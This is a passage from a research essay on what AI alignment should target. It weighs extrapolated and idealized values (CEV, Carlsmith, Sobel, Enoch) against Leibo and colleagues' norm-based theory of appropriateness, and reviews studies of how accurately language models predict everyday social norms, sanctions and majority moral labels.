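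Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that the outcomes may converge, so that the order stops mattering after enough reflection. He treats this as a hope, and guesses that where individuals end up depends a fair amount on where they start. The second is that people could tolerate some indeterminacy. "Bald" is a vague word, yet some people are clearly bald. Similarly, even if the plausible idealized versions of Carlsmith disagree about much else, hardly any of them would devote his life to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did that now.

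This second reply suits CEV quite well, because the AI is meant to act only where wishes cohere. All three of Ruth's possible views forbid the lie about the brakes, and a system could act on that without deciding which view is really hers. Yudkowsky also accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and says he would not mind as long as each was a good place to live. But the more the possible views differ, the fewer cases the target covers. Ruth's differ on the dying woman and the man with a year to live, so a system could not use her reflective values to decide what to do in either case.

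### The fully informed self as a stranger

Full information is also a much stronger condition than it sounds. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, called galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing among tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe tells him that it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

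By assumption, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He still has to decide whether that process reveals something precious or merely turns people into aliens. The same doubt arises about a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterward. On the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about value that could show which description is right.

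Some philosophers doubt that a fully informed self is even possible. To rank the lives open to you, this self would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences exclude others. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which someone who has kissed many times can no longer experience as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that taking in so many points of view would change a person so profoundly that it is unclear why the original person should accept the resulting advice. Sobel concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach was unworkable. By 2009 he considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible ones available, though he did not claim to have answered every objection.

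One reply is to make reflection less demanding. As Sobel notes, Bernard Williams required only that a person be free of false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they could imagine the options accurately. In the fifth row of the company example, employees just learn a few facts about their firm and hear both sides, which doesn't require vast intelligence either.

Yudkowsky can also appeal to his notion of distance. Carlsmith can't comprehend galaxy Joe's wishes, so they should have little power to make anything specific happen. Yudkowsky says he could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but only for a comprehensible reason. This answers the demand to build the mirror world, but it is a weaker answer to the warning against the puppies, because Yudkowsky gives distant selves more power to object than to command, and galaxy Joe can phrase his preference as an objection.

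### Why the idealized verdict should count

Even if each person had a single, recognizable idealized self, it would be unclear why that self's values should have authority. David Enoch raised this problem in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* as an objection to theories on which a person's attitudes make things valuable. He compares idealization to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense because there is a correct time that a working watch tracks better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make it wrong. Similarly, he argues, it makes sense to improve people's desires if the improved desires track an independent truth about value. Someone who thinks that desires create value has no such reason and should simply use the desires people have. But people's actual desires give implausible results, so Enoch suspects that philosophers add idealization as an ad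 hoc fix.

Sobel replies that the improvement tracks what the options are really like. When your desire rests on a false picture of something, you want it as you imagine it, and better information lets you respond to it as it is. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best cleans her palate between samples, and we can see why without knowing the right answer in advance. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has argued that both camps overlook how different the roles of idealization can be.

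Sobel's reply seems right about information, but it covers only part of CEV. Fred wants the diamond, and if he knows where it is, he knows which box to ask for. But removing his hatred of Steve favors one of his desires over another. Carlsmith makes this point about eight examples that philosophers might use to motivate idealization. Only one, about a man who cares for a robot dog because he believes it is conscious, clearly involves a factual mistake. In the others, the person has to settle a conflict that more facts do not settle, such as circular preferences among holiday destinations or a sadistic desire that they wish they didn't have.

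Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure. If people choose it using their present attitudes, those attitudes escape the scrutiny that everything else receives, and people may disagree about which procedure to use. The definition becomes circular if the choice depends on their idealized attitudes instead. A procedure also gains little support from the approval of the person it produces. As Carlsmith points out, someone who brainwashed you into loving paperclips could easily make you grateful for the treatment. Yudkowsky recognized the circularity in 2004, and his solution was to start from the present self and proceed in rounds. The procedure first works out what a person would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. It then works out what that wiser person would count as wisdom, and keeps track of the growing distance from the present self.

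Enoch's objection is weaker against CEV than against the philosophical theories. Those theories are accounts of what makes something valuable, whereas an engineer choosing a target needs only a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Yudkowsky's reason is that people would otherwise have to live with mistakes they could have foreseen and would regret. This is a strong argument for some reflection but a much weaker one for unlimited reflection.

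Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as advisers. A person can consult them and defer to them to varying degrees, but must take responsibility for the choice. This is sensible advice for a person, but it gives a machine no fixed target. A reader of his essay suggested taking small steps instead. People would first fix their most obvious problems, such as the risk of extinction, and then decide on the next step from that improved situation. The reader conceded that even the simplest of these steps involves a value judgment and may shift the balance among a person's conflicting desires. Ruth approves of every step on both of her routes, yet one leaves her willing to tell a dying man that he is healthy, and the other leaves her unwilling to comfort a dying woman with a lie.

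## The case that shared norms are all there is to learn

Ruth's two routes end in different places because nothing beneath her principles decides between the routes. Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for anything beneath such principles. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that people mostly do what their community treats as appropriate. In their view, norms, courts and legislatures hold a society together even when its members disagree about values, and there is no hidden common goal for an AI to discover. They cite CEV as the purest example of the idea they reject.

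Leibo and colleagues think that social influence accounts for the vast majority of behavior. If they are right, a model that had learned a community's surface norms would know most of what there is to know about its values. They don't go as far as claiming that norms are *all* there is, since they allow that family habits, personal history and physical facts, such as that fire burns, also shape behavior.

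### Acting by completing a pattern

The theory treats each person as having something like a language model in the brain, already trained on the surrounding culture. Someone who has to act behaves as if answering three questions:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. Who am I here: a parent, a customer, a judge?
3. How do people like me usually behave when this happens?

The third answer is the action. People don't have to recite the questions to act this way, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the process might work. Alice sees an apple and a banana. Seeing them brings back memories that she is hungry and likes apples, and her network continues the story in the most likely way, with Alice eating the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will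 probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would count for more than Bob's request, and would come back to her whenever she saw apples. If there were a plate in place of the banana, she wouldn't need a memory to stop her from eating it, because her network already contains the knowledge that people don't eat plates.

Alice then remembers what she did, which can affect what she does next time. Patterns that recur often enough pass from memory into the network and become automatic. This is how people learn to lower their voices indoors without thinking, or how close to stand to a stranger without being able to state the rule.

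Norms arise when many such people interact. A convention is a pattern that people repeat because of precedent, such as driving on the left. A sanction is any sign of approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. Behavior counts as normative when a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it. Sanctions work largely by informing bystanders. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister will never hear of it.

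This account explains descriptive norms by precedent and injunctive norms by sanctioning. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm also included a preference for following the rule if others do. Leibo and colleagues try to explain norms without that preference.

### Conduct without a fixed scale

Economists often explain a choice by assigning each outcome a number, called its utility, and assuming that people pick the option with the highest expected utility. Leibo and colleagues object that the economist has to supply these numbers from outside the theory, although tastes often follow from behavior. For example, someone who remembers many happy hours listening to 16th-century Mongolian folk music concludes that they like it, and plays it again. Chili plants evolved a chemical that activates pain receptors in mammals, yet people raised on spicy food often prefer their food that way.

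Some choices don't fit on a single scale at all. Leibo and colleagues describe someone choosing a vacation whose health-conscious side prefers a beach to the mountains. Their adventurous side prefers the mountains to a foreign city, and their intellectual side prefers the city to the beach. A utility function *u* would have to satisfy

*u*(beach) > *u*(mountains) > *u*(city) > *u*(beach),

which is impossible. The theory has no trouble with this, because each pair of options can bring a different side of the person to the fore.

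Leibo and colleagues concede that a utility theory could be extended to cover the same facts, so their argument is that their own theory is simpler. It is hard to be sure of that, because a modeler who no longer has to choose utilities must still choose which memories and questions to give the network, and the right selection could produce almost any behavior. They also say that the network has a "latent preference ordering", which anyone could find by offering it pairs of options. They deny only that a single fixed ordering comes first and causes the behavior.

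### What text passes on

Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a language and culture have much the same network and differ mainly in their memories. They also assume that a language model trained on enough of a culture's writing is a good proxy for that network. If both are true, a model trained on text is learning the right kind of thing, namely what people do in each situation and how others respond.

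In 2016, AI safety researchers asked how to make a cleaning robot throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cell phones. They expected it to be hard to write a reward function that captured this common sense. A language model has already learned that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone, and an engineer can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

This match between people and models is partly built into the theory, which starts by describing people as language models. Its evidence from neuroscience includes a 2021 experiment in which a language model predicted most of the explainable activity in the brain's language network. That result is evidence about how people process sentences, but it doesn't show whether they care about anything besides shared norms.

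In the 2024 version of the theory, Leibo and colleagues also point out that people usually say "this is how we do it around here" and rarely rank all the alternatives. They imagine someone who is a communist, a Christian, a cowboy and a computational biologist. The communists and cowboys rank three actions *a*₁ > *a*₂ > *a*₃, and the Christians and biologists rank them in the opposite order. All four groups put the compromise, *a*₂, second. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the three actions would tie at four points each. But this person hears only each group's favorite, so they hear *a*₁ and *a*₃ twice each and never hear *a*₂. As a result, this person learns to take one extreme or the other, which Leibo and colleagues suggest is one way that opinions polarize.

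A model trained on the same talk would have the same gap. It would learn what each group favors and, since people also write about what they punish, what each group condemns. It would learn less about how each group ranks everything in between. That matters for Barnett's proposal to use a model's judgments to score outcomes, because many choices are between imperfect options. Post-training can fill part of the gap, since a rater who compares two mediocre answers provides a ranking that nobody would have written down.

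A model may also be unable to answer the first of the three questions, because it often can't tell whether its user is alone in a library or with friends in a casino. Its developers therefore make it bland enough for the strictest setting. More training on norms would not fix this, since the model may already know both standards and lack only the information about which one applies.

### Standards that belong to a role

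Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also reject preferences as the target, but for different reasons. They point out that a person's preferences change over time, conflict across contexts and are built out of reasons and values, so satisfying them is a poor goal for any system with a broad job. They propose that an AI should instead meet the normative standards of its social role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do.

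When a rater picks between two answers, the pick may express the rater's own opinion. But Leibo and colleagues note that developers can also use raters as a court uses jurors, who apply the law as the judge explains it whether or not they like it. The pick is then evidence about a standard rather than about the rater's private attitude.

Leibo and colleagues define a norm as whatever a community sanctions, while Tan and colleagues want standards that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed to. Old office manuals could teach a model what employers expected of a good secretary, but not what secretaries would have agreed to. So a model could learn a role's existing norms from text and still not learn the standards Tan and colleagues want.

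### What people want and what they are told to want

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a culture's norms and its members' values are different kinds of things. He says you can find your values by imagining things and noticing which feel "yummy" or fill you with longing. Goodness, as he thinks people usually use the word, consists of the messages they spread about what others should value. Children learn it from parents, teachers, religious figures and films, and some of it seems designed to make children easier to manage.

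His main example is gay men's attraction to other men. Many societies have condemned it, which has mostly produced shame and concealment without changing the attraction. Leibo and colleagues suggest that any preferences without a social origin are probably weak and easy for sanctions to override. Their suggestion fits the case of chili peppers, but sexual orientation is a serious difficulty for it.

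A commenter replied that Wentworth had overlooked norms that people make their own. For example, a 12-year-old girl may be thrilled by the idea of wearing a crop top with giant sweatpants. She got the idea from older teenagers and celebrities, but her enthusiasm is real. Wentworth agreed that a message becomes part of someone's values once it triggers the feeling directly. The two views then differ mainly over how much of what people want began as a norm, which probably varies a good deal between clothes and sex.

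Wentworth's test also has problems. Another commenter sincerely values helping sick friends but finds the thought of shopping for one merely annoying. A third asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals and has learned from everyone that it is wrong. Wentworth's account implies that the sadist's values favor torture. Wentworth largely accepted this, adding that the sadist might hold back to keep friends. The test seems to detect strong desires, which are only some of the things a person might stand by after reflection. Wentworth doesn't recommend simply acting on those desires. In *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), he argues that people can keep the good parts of goodness without most of the rest.

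### The reformer

A moral reformer presents a different problem. Suppose everyone in a town approves of a custom and punishes those who break it. One woman says, "We all approve of this custom, and it is wrong."

According to Leibo and colleagues, calling something moral asserts that the community approves of it and disapproves of the alternative. By the same reasoning, calling a custom wrong would assert that the community disapproves of it. A woman who said that her town approves of a custom but that the custom is wrong would then be contradicting herself. But her neighbors would understand her, and nobody would answer her by taking a poll. "Wrong" therefore seems to mean something other than "disapproved of here".

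Leibo and colleagues could drop the claim about meaning and keep their claim that the function of moral talk is to sanction. The woman's remark would then be the first sanction against the custom, an attempt to change the town's opinion rather than report it. This describes quite well what reformers do, but it doesn't explain what she and her neighbors disagree about.

The theory does better at explaining where reformers come from. The woman may also belong to a church or a profession, and she may ask what a Christian or a doctor like her should do. Leibo and colleagues note that demands for reform come from people's identities at least as often as from cost-benefit calculations. A person's network can also blend several influences into something not found in any of them. However, if she condemned a custom that every group she belongs to accepts, her sentence would still make sense.

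### How norms change, and whether they improve

One person's defiance does very little to change precedent, so a norm usually changes only when many people act together. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority passed about 25% of the group. Sanctioning also reinforces itself, since the more often people see others frown at smokers, the more likely they are to frown too. A legislature can change a written rule much faster, and people who at first obey only when someone is watching may later obey out of habit.

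Leibo and colleagues write that "repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection", and that such norms are no more likely to move toward sound arguments than unsound ones. If that is true, hearing the best case on each side would leave many judgments unchanged, and we could learn little from idealized values about how people actually change.

Norms can also collapse when people discover that others dislike them too. In the invented company, if the 20 supporters of reporting who join in the shunning learned the true count and stopped, support for a colleague who reports would rise from 35 to 55 without anyone changing their mind. The 2024 paper describes this process and says that people then switch to their "true preference". But a model that learned only norms would lack the private preferences that differ from them, so it could not tell which norms were about to collapse.

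Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate conduct is not always good, and slavery is one of their examples. But they deny that anyone can rank norms from a neutral standpoint, a "view from nowhere". In their view, a community can call a change in its norms an improvement only if the new norms serve some goal better. Forecasters, for example, have good reason to prefer habits that make their predictions more accurate.

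Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a quilt, as opposed to seeing something "true and deep" more clearly. On this view, societies progress by finding ways for people with different values to live together, cooperate and settle conflicts without violence. They add that this doesn't mean "anything goes", since plural societies have practical reasons to defend fair procedures and condemn war crimes.

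So under this theory, a change can count as an improvement only relative to a goal. If the goal of living together means including everyone on fair terms, it clearly favors abolishing slavery. If it means only stability, a slave society that keeps the peace by force might meet the goal, and Leibo and colleagues list coercion among the things that keep societies stable. Choosing the fairer reading is a moral judgment that doesn't follow from the existence of norms. Defenders of reflective values are in a similar position, because someone has to choose the procedure for reflection too.

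The difficulty becomes practical when communities customize their own AI systems, as Leibo and colleagues recommend. In their 2024 paper, they consider an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The chatbot would be behaving appropriately by that network's norms. Leibo and colleagues say that whether the company supplying the underlying model should step in depends on the circumstances and the law. The wider society's norms may give the company a reason to refuse, but they could not if that society shared the extremists' view.

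## How well models predict everyday norms

If Leibo and colleagues are right that a model trained on a culture's writing learns that culture's sense of what is appropriate, its estimates of appropriateness should match what people say in a survey. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this with American social norms in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They paired 37 behaviors, such as eating, flirting and belching, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to create 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

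The researchers then described each scenario to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. They told it to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario, and to estimate the average rating. They asked five times and averaged the replies. The estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average.

The researchers also measured how far each participant's ratings were from the group averages. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than the ratings of all 555 participants. Because participants could only give whole numbers, the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-4.5's estimates rounded, and these were still closer than the ratings of 553 participants. OpenAI soon retired GPT-4.5, so the researchers ran the same test on three newer models in August 2025.

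| Model | Average error | Participants it outperformed | The same, with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%) but had a larger average error. The two measures can disagree because explained variance is unaffected by a consistent shift in the predictions. A model that placed every scenario exactly one point too low would explain all of the variance but have an average error of one point.

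### Where the models went wrong

A model with a small average error can still be far off on some scenarios. These are five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, with the other models' estimates.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
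| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants took "read in church" to mean reading hymns and scripture, while three of the models treated it as a private distraction from the service. Films and novels may make kissing at the movies seem more acceptable than people actually find it. The models may also have judged mumbling in a cinema too harshly because mumbling sounds bad in general, even though it is the most considerate way to talk there. They call these explanations speculative, and suggest that the errors may reflect limits on what anyone could learn about manners from text alone.

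The table gives only partial support for such limits. The other models almost entirely avoided GPT-4.5's largest error, and GPT-5 made the opposite mistake about reading in church. Three-word descriptions are also ambiguous, so some errors may come from how the words were interpreted rather than from misjudging the norm. The two cinema scenarios are better evidence because all four models erred in the same direction on both. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60.

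### Why nearly every participant lost

The comparison with individuals is much less impressive than it sounds, because the participants gave their own ratings while the models estimated the average. Someone who thinks chewing gum in class is perfectly fine would honestly answer 8 or 9, even knowing that most Americans disagree, and the scoring would count that answer as an error.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that people's ratings of a scenario follow a bell curve around the average with standard deviation *σ*. The typical distance between one person's rating and the average is then

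*σ*√(2/π) ≈ 0.8*σ*.

With *σ* = 2, that distance is 1.6 points. A model with a typical error of 0.7 easily beats such a person, even if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. The assumed *σ* is realistic, because the median standard error of the survey averages was 0.32, which implies a standard deviation between 2.0 and 2.3 with 40 to 50 ratings per scenario.

Over 50 scenarios, a person's average error would typically fall within about 0.17 of 1.6. An average of 0.7 would be more than five standard deviations away, so a participant would hardly ever get one that low by luck. Even if all 555 participants had known every average perfectly but reported their own views instead, the model would still have finished ahead of all of them.

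The test counts only the average human answer as correct, so people are at a disadvantage when their own opinions differ from it. The mathematician Olle Häggström took the opposite view in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), writing that the game was "rigged in favor of humans" because human answers define what counts as correct. He also noted, rightly, that the test measures knowledge of the norms, not willingness to follow them.

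Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but reply that people rating appropriateness report what they think the shared standard is more than their own taste. If so, each participant was also estimating the norm, and the scatter among their ratings shows how often people misjudge it. This is plausible for belching at a family dinner, where most people would describe the rule and their own view in the same words. The ratings alone are not enough to test this interpretation, because someone who misjudges the norm can give the same number as someone who disagrees with it.

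The average error of 0.68 does not depend on any of this. It is small on a ten-point scale, but it could have been lower. Someone who knew the true American averages would have missed the survey averages by only about 0.26, because of sampling error.

### When people estimate the average too

In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), the same four researchers gave 320 people and six models the same task, which was to estimate the average ratings of the 555 scenarios. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the mismatch in the first comparison does not fully explain their advantage.

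Part of the human error probably comes from how people used the scale. Even when asked for a population average, they often gave an extreme answer, as if each behavior were either right or wrong. Someone who answers 0 for singing on a bus may still know that it is less offensive than fighting on one.

Models also tended to repeat their own errors from one run to the next, and different models tended to make the same errors, so averaging several models helped little. Averaging people's estimates improved accuracy dramatically because their errors were idiosyncratic. Combinations of human and model estimates did substantially better than either alone.

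A standard formula explains the difference. If *n* estimates have errors of equal variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the error of their average has variance

*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

When the correlation between errors, *ρ*, is zero, averaging 100 estimates cuts the typical error to a tenth. Among the four models in the 2025 study, the mean correlation was about 0.49. Averaging any number of models like these would leave at least √0.49, or 70%, of a single model's typical error.

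Different models often make the same mistakes, which affects Barnett's proposal to use a model's judgments to score another system. Checking one model against five others would miss many of its mistakes. A few hundred ordinary people would be a better check, at least on manners.

### Differences between societies

The 89% could also give too generous an impression of how much the models know about the United States in particular. Write the average rating of scenario *c* in society *s* as

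*m*(*c*) + *d*(*s*, *c*),

where *m* is the average over all societies and *d* is how far society *s* departs from it. People nearly everywhere prefer laughing at a party to laughing at a funeral. If such differences between scenarios are large and the departures are small, a model that had learned only *m* would predict the norms of almost any country quite well.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares model estimates with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a six-point scale. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating for each scenario. Across the scenarios within a society, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey, but the average fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 when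 societies were compared on one scenario at a time. Sampling noise explains little of the lower figure, since even perfect knowledge of the societies would have produced a correlation of about 0.90. The models also made societies look too similar, estimating differences less than half as large as those in the survey.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences when someone finds the behavior vulgar. If they are right, text is the best record of norms that people find worth mentioning. For example, guidebooks warn travelers about kissing in public, but hardly anyone writes about where it is rude to read a newspaper.

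Asking in the local language helped modestly. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's estimates were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the surveyed norms of at least three other societies were closer to these default answers than the surveyed American norms were.

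The models were also poor at judging how norms had changed over time. The researchers asked them to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, and compared the estimated change with a survey from 2000 to 2003. Always guessing that a behavior had become more acceptable would have been right 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right 65% of the time, and the other three models between 46% and 52%.

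The human samples were not representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. However, students and full samples gave almost identical averages, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. The gap between the two kinds of accuracy is so large that better sampling probably wouldn't close it.

### What happens after someone breaks a norm

Appropriateness ratings measure what people disapprove of, but not how they react to it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict these reactions. They took 450 norm violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear, from everyday situations that people had described online, and asked 871 Americans how various observers would and should respond to a violation.

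The answers depended on how well the observer knew the offender. People expected family and close friends to do nothing 22% of the time, coworkers and acquaintances 38%, and strangers 60%. Expected confrontation fell from 35% for family and close friends to 8% for strangers. People expected gossip but did not endorse it.

Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, predicted sanctions more often than people did. They were least accurate for strangers, where people mostly expected inaction. They were also less accurate about what observers *should* do than about what observers *would* do, at least for family, friends and acquaintances. When asked for the ideal response, the models tended to shift from gossip to open confrontation, while people still favored restraint.

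Rai and colleagues suspect that writing contains too much outrage and too little everyday tolerance, and that post-training may reward models for condemning things decisively. They tested only models that had gone through post-training, so they cannot say which stage of training is responsible. The first explanation fits what people tend to write down. If someone plays loud music on a train, people are probably more likely to write about a traveler who shouts at them than about the passengers who ignore it.

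Leibo and colleagues define norms by sanctions, so by their standard a model misrepresents a norm if it correctly identifies what people disapprove of but overestimates how often they act on that disapproval.

### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

The witnessed-crime experiment in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* asked six models whether reporting the crime is right, whether they would report it themselves, and whether people report it. On average, the models said more than 90% of the time that reporting is right, and at nearly the same rate, also above 90%, that they would do it themselves. They said about 50% of the time that people report it, which is about 40 percentage points lower.

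The predictions about people vary with the severity of the crime and the closeness of the offender in the same direction as in earlier research on human witnesses, but this does not establish that 50% is the right level. The experimenters checked the predictions against four annotators on 80 cases. The models ranked the cases much as the annotators did, but differed from them by about 25 percentage points on average.

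That check has a more basic flaw. The annotators gave their opinions on whether each case *should* be reported, and the experimenters compared those opinions with predictions of what people do. The experimenters concede that they cannot say how closely the predictions match real behavior.

The size of the gap also varies with the model. The experimenters ran the same questions on four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and post-training. The share of yes answers about what people do ranged from 11% to 78%. One version reversed the usual order, answering yes to 75% of questions about what people do and 58% of questions about what is right. A 40-point gap is therefore not simply a fact about human conduct that any model will learn from text.

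A model that says whether it would report the crime is only describing its own conduct, and it may act differently when it has the chance to report someone. Its answer does not measure any of the five things it could learn about people's values.

### Which of the five objects the studies measure

The surveys of appropriateness come closest to measuring injunctive norms, but they rely on stated opinions. Participants rated how appropriate each behavior was, and researchers treated the average rating as the norm. The researchers did not observe whether people actually objected to a behavior, such as belching in a restaurant.

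For everyday manners, it is probably harmless to substitute what people say about a behavior for what they believe others say. The 2026 follow-up gives some evidence for this, because pooling Americans' estimates of the average opinion removed much of the error. If most Americans had misjudged what other Americans think, their estimates would have been wrong in the same direction, and pooling would have preserved the error. Pluralistic ignorance therefore seems to be limited in these 555 scenarios.

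When the injunctive norm and stated opinion nearly coincide, a model that has learned either one will pass the test, so passing doesn't show which one it learned. Private attitudes are probably close as well, since few people have a reason to hide their views on eating in an elevator. Telling these targets apart would require cases where they differ, as in the invented company.

Descriptive norms have received a weaker test. Rai and colleagues compared models with people's beliefs about what observers would do, which fits the part of the definition about what people are believed to do. They note that those beliefs may themselves be too harsh, in which case the models would be even farther from actual behavior than from the survey. Neither that study nor the one on witnessed crimes measured what people did.

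None of the designs measures reflectively endorsed values. Participants rated kissing at the movies without first learning anything new about it or hearing opposing arguments, and the models' task was to match those ratings.

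## What agreement with majority labels shows

The surveys of manners compared models with an average rating, which changes as opinion changes. Many tests of moral judgment are cruder and allow only one correct answer per case. Several people judge an act, the dataset records the answer most of them gave, called the majority label, and a model scores a point for matching it. A model can match majority labels very often and still be poor at predicting how people disagree or explaining why they judge as they do.

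### Social Chemistry, ETHICS and Delphi

In 2020, Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published Social Chemistry 101, a collection of about 292,000 rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote about everyday situations. One rule is that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Workers also guessed how many people would agree with a rule, so the collection contains beliefs about other people's opinions as well as the workers' own opinions.

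ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the same year, includes a task in which a model must classify the conduct in many short stories as wrong or not. To keep only clear cases, they discarded stories on which annotators disagreed. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a model trained to give a verdict, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay", on any act a user described. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, held 1.7 million judgments, including material from both earlier collections.

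Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that predicting popular verdicts is different from reasoning well about morality. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to math questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They also cite work from 2022 in which models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but reversed their verdicts when experimenters reworded a case without changing its moral content. These reversals are a problem whatever the target is. The math comparison, however, assumes that moral questions have answers beyond what people say. It doesn't apply if the target is stated opinion, because a system would then have to reproduce popular errors to be accurate.

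Researchers have gradually begun to ask models for reasons, check whether their answers stay the same when irrelevant details change, or grade their reasoning against a list of points. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one collected verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared them with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' labels or expert opinion. Only 27 assessed the quality of a model's reasoning, and 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable rather than whether it matched the standard. None investigated whether the reasons a model gave actually produced its verdict.

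### What five annotators can show

Suppose that 60% of a population finds an act acceptable and that a dataset takes the majority answer of five people chosen at random. The label agrees with the population if at least three of the five accept the act, which has probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Nearly a third of such labels would therefore be wrong about the majority. With 25 annotators the label would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. Adding annotators makes the label a better guide to the majority, but it still doesn't show that 40% of people disagree, so an act that 60% accept can get the same label as one that 99% accept.

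A high overall score can hide how little a model knows about contested cases. In a hypothetical benchmark where a fifth of the acts divide people 60 to 40 and the rest divide them 95 to 5, a model that knew the population's majority view on every act would match about 94% of the labels. A model that knew the majority view on the easy acts but guessed at random on the contested ones would match about 90%.

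Discarding the acts on which annotators disagree makes this worse. If the designers kept only acts on which all five annotators agreed, they would keep 77% of the easy acts and 9% of the contested ones, so contested acts would fall from 20% of the benchmark to less than 3%. This would remove most of the cases on which the choice of target makes a difference, though it is reasonable for a test of whether a model labels murder as wrong.

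Even a perfectly accurate majority label may not show which target a model has learned. In the invented company, most people favor reporting in their stated opinions, private attitudes and reflective views, so a model that matches the label "report" could have learned any of the three.

Snoswell and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, so there is no ground truth for a label to record. Different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and the combined judgments may contradict one another even if each person is consistent. In an invented case, a bored guest whose first appointment is at nine tells the host, "I have an early start tomorrow."

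| | Is it a lie? | Is every lie wrong? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority label | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's row is consistent. The last row implies that the remark is a lie, that every lie is wrong, and that the remark is not wrong. A model that matched all three labels would get a perfect score for a contradictory view that nobody holds.

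### Keeping the disagreement

One alternative is to have the model predict what share of people would accept an act. If the true share is *p* and the model predicts *q*, its average penalty under a standard scoring rule is
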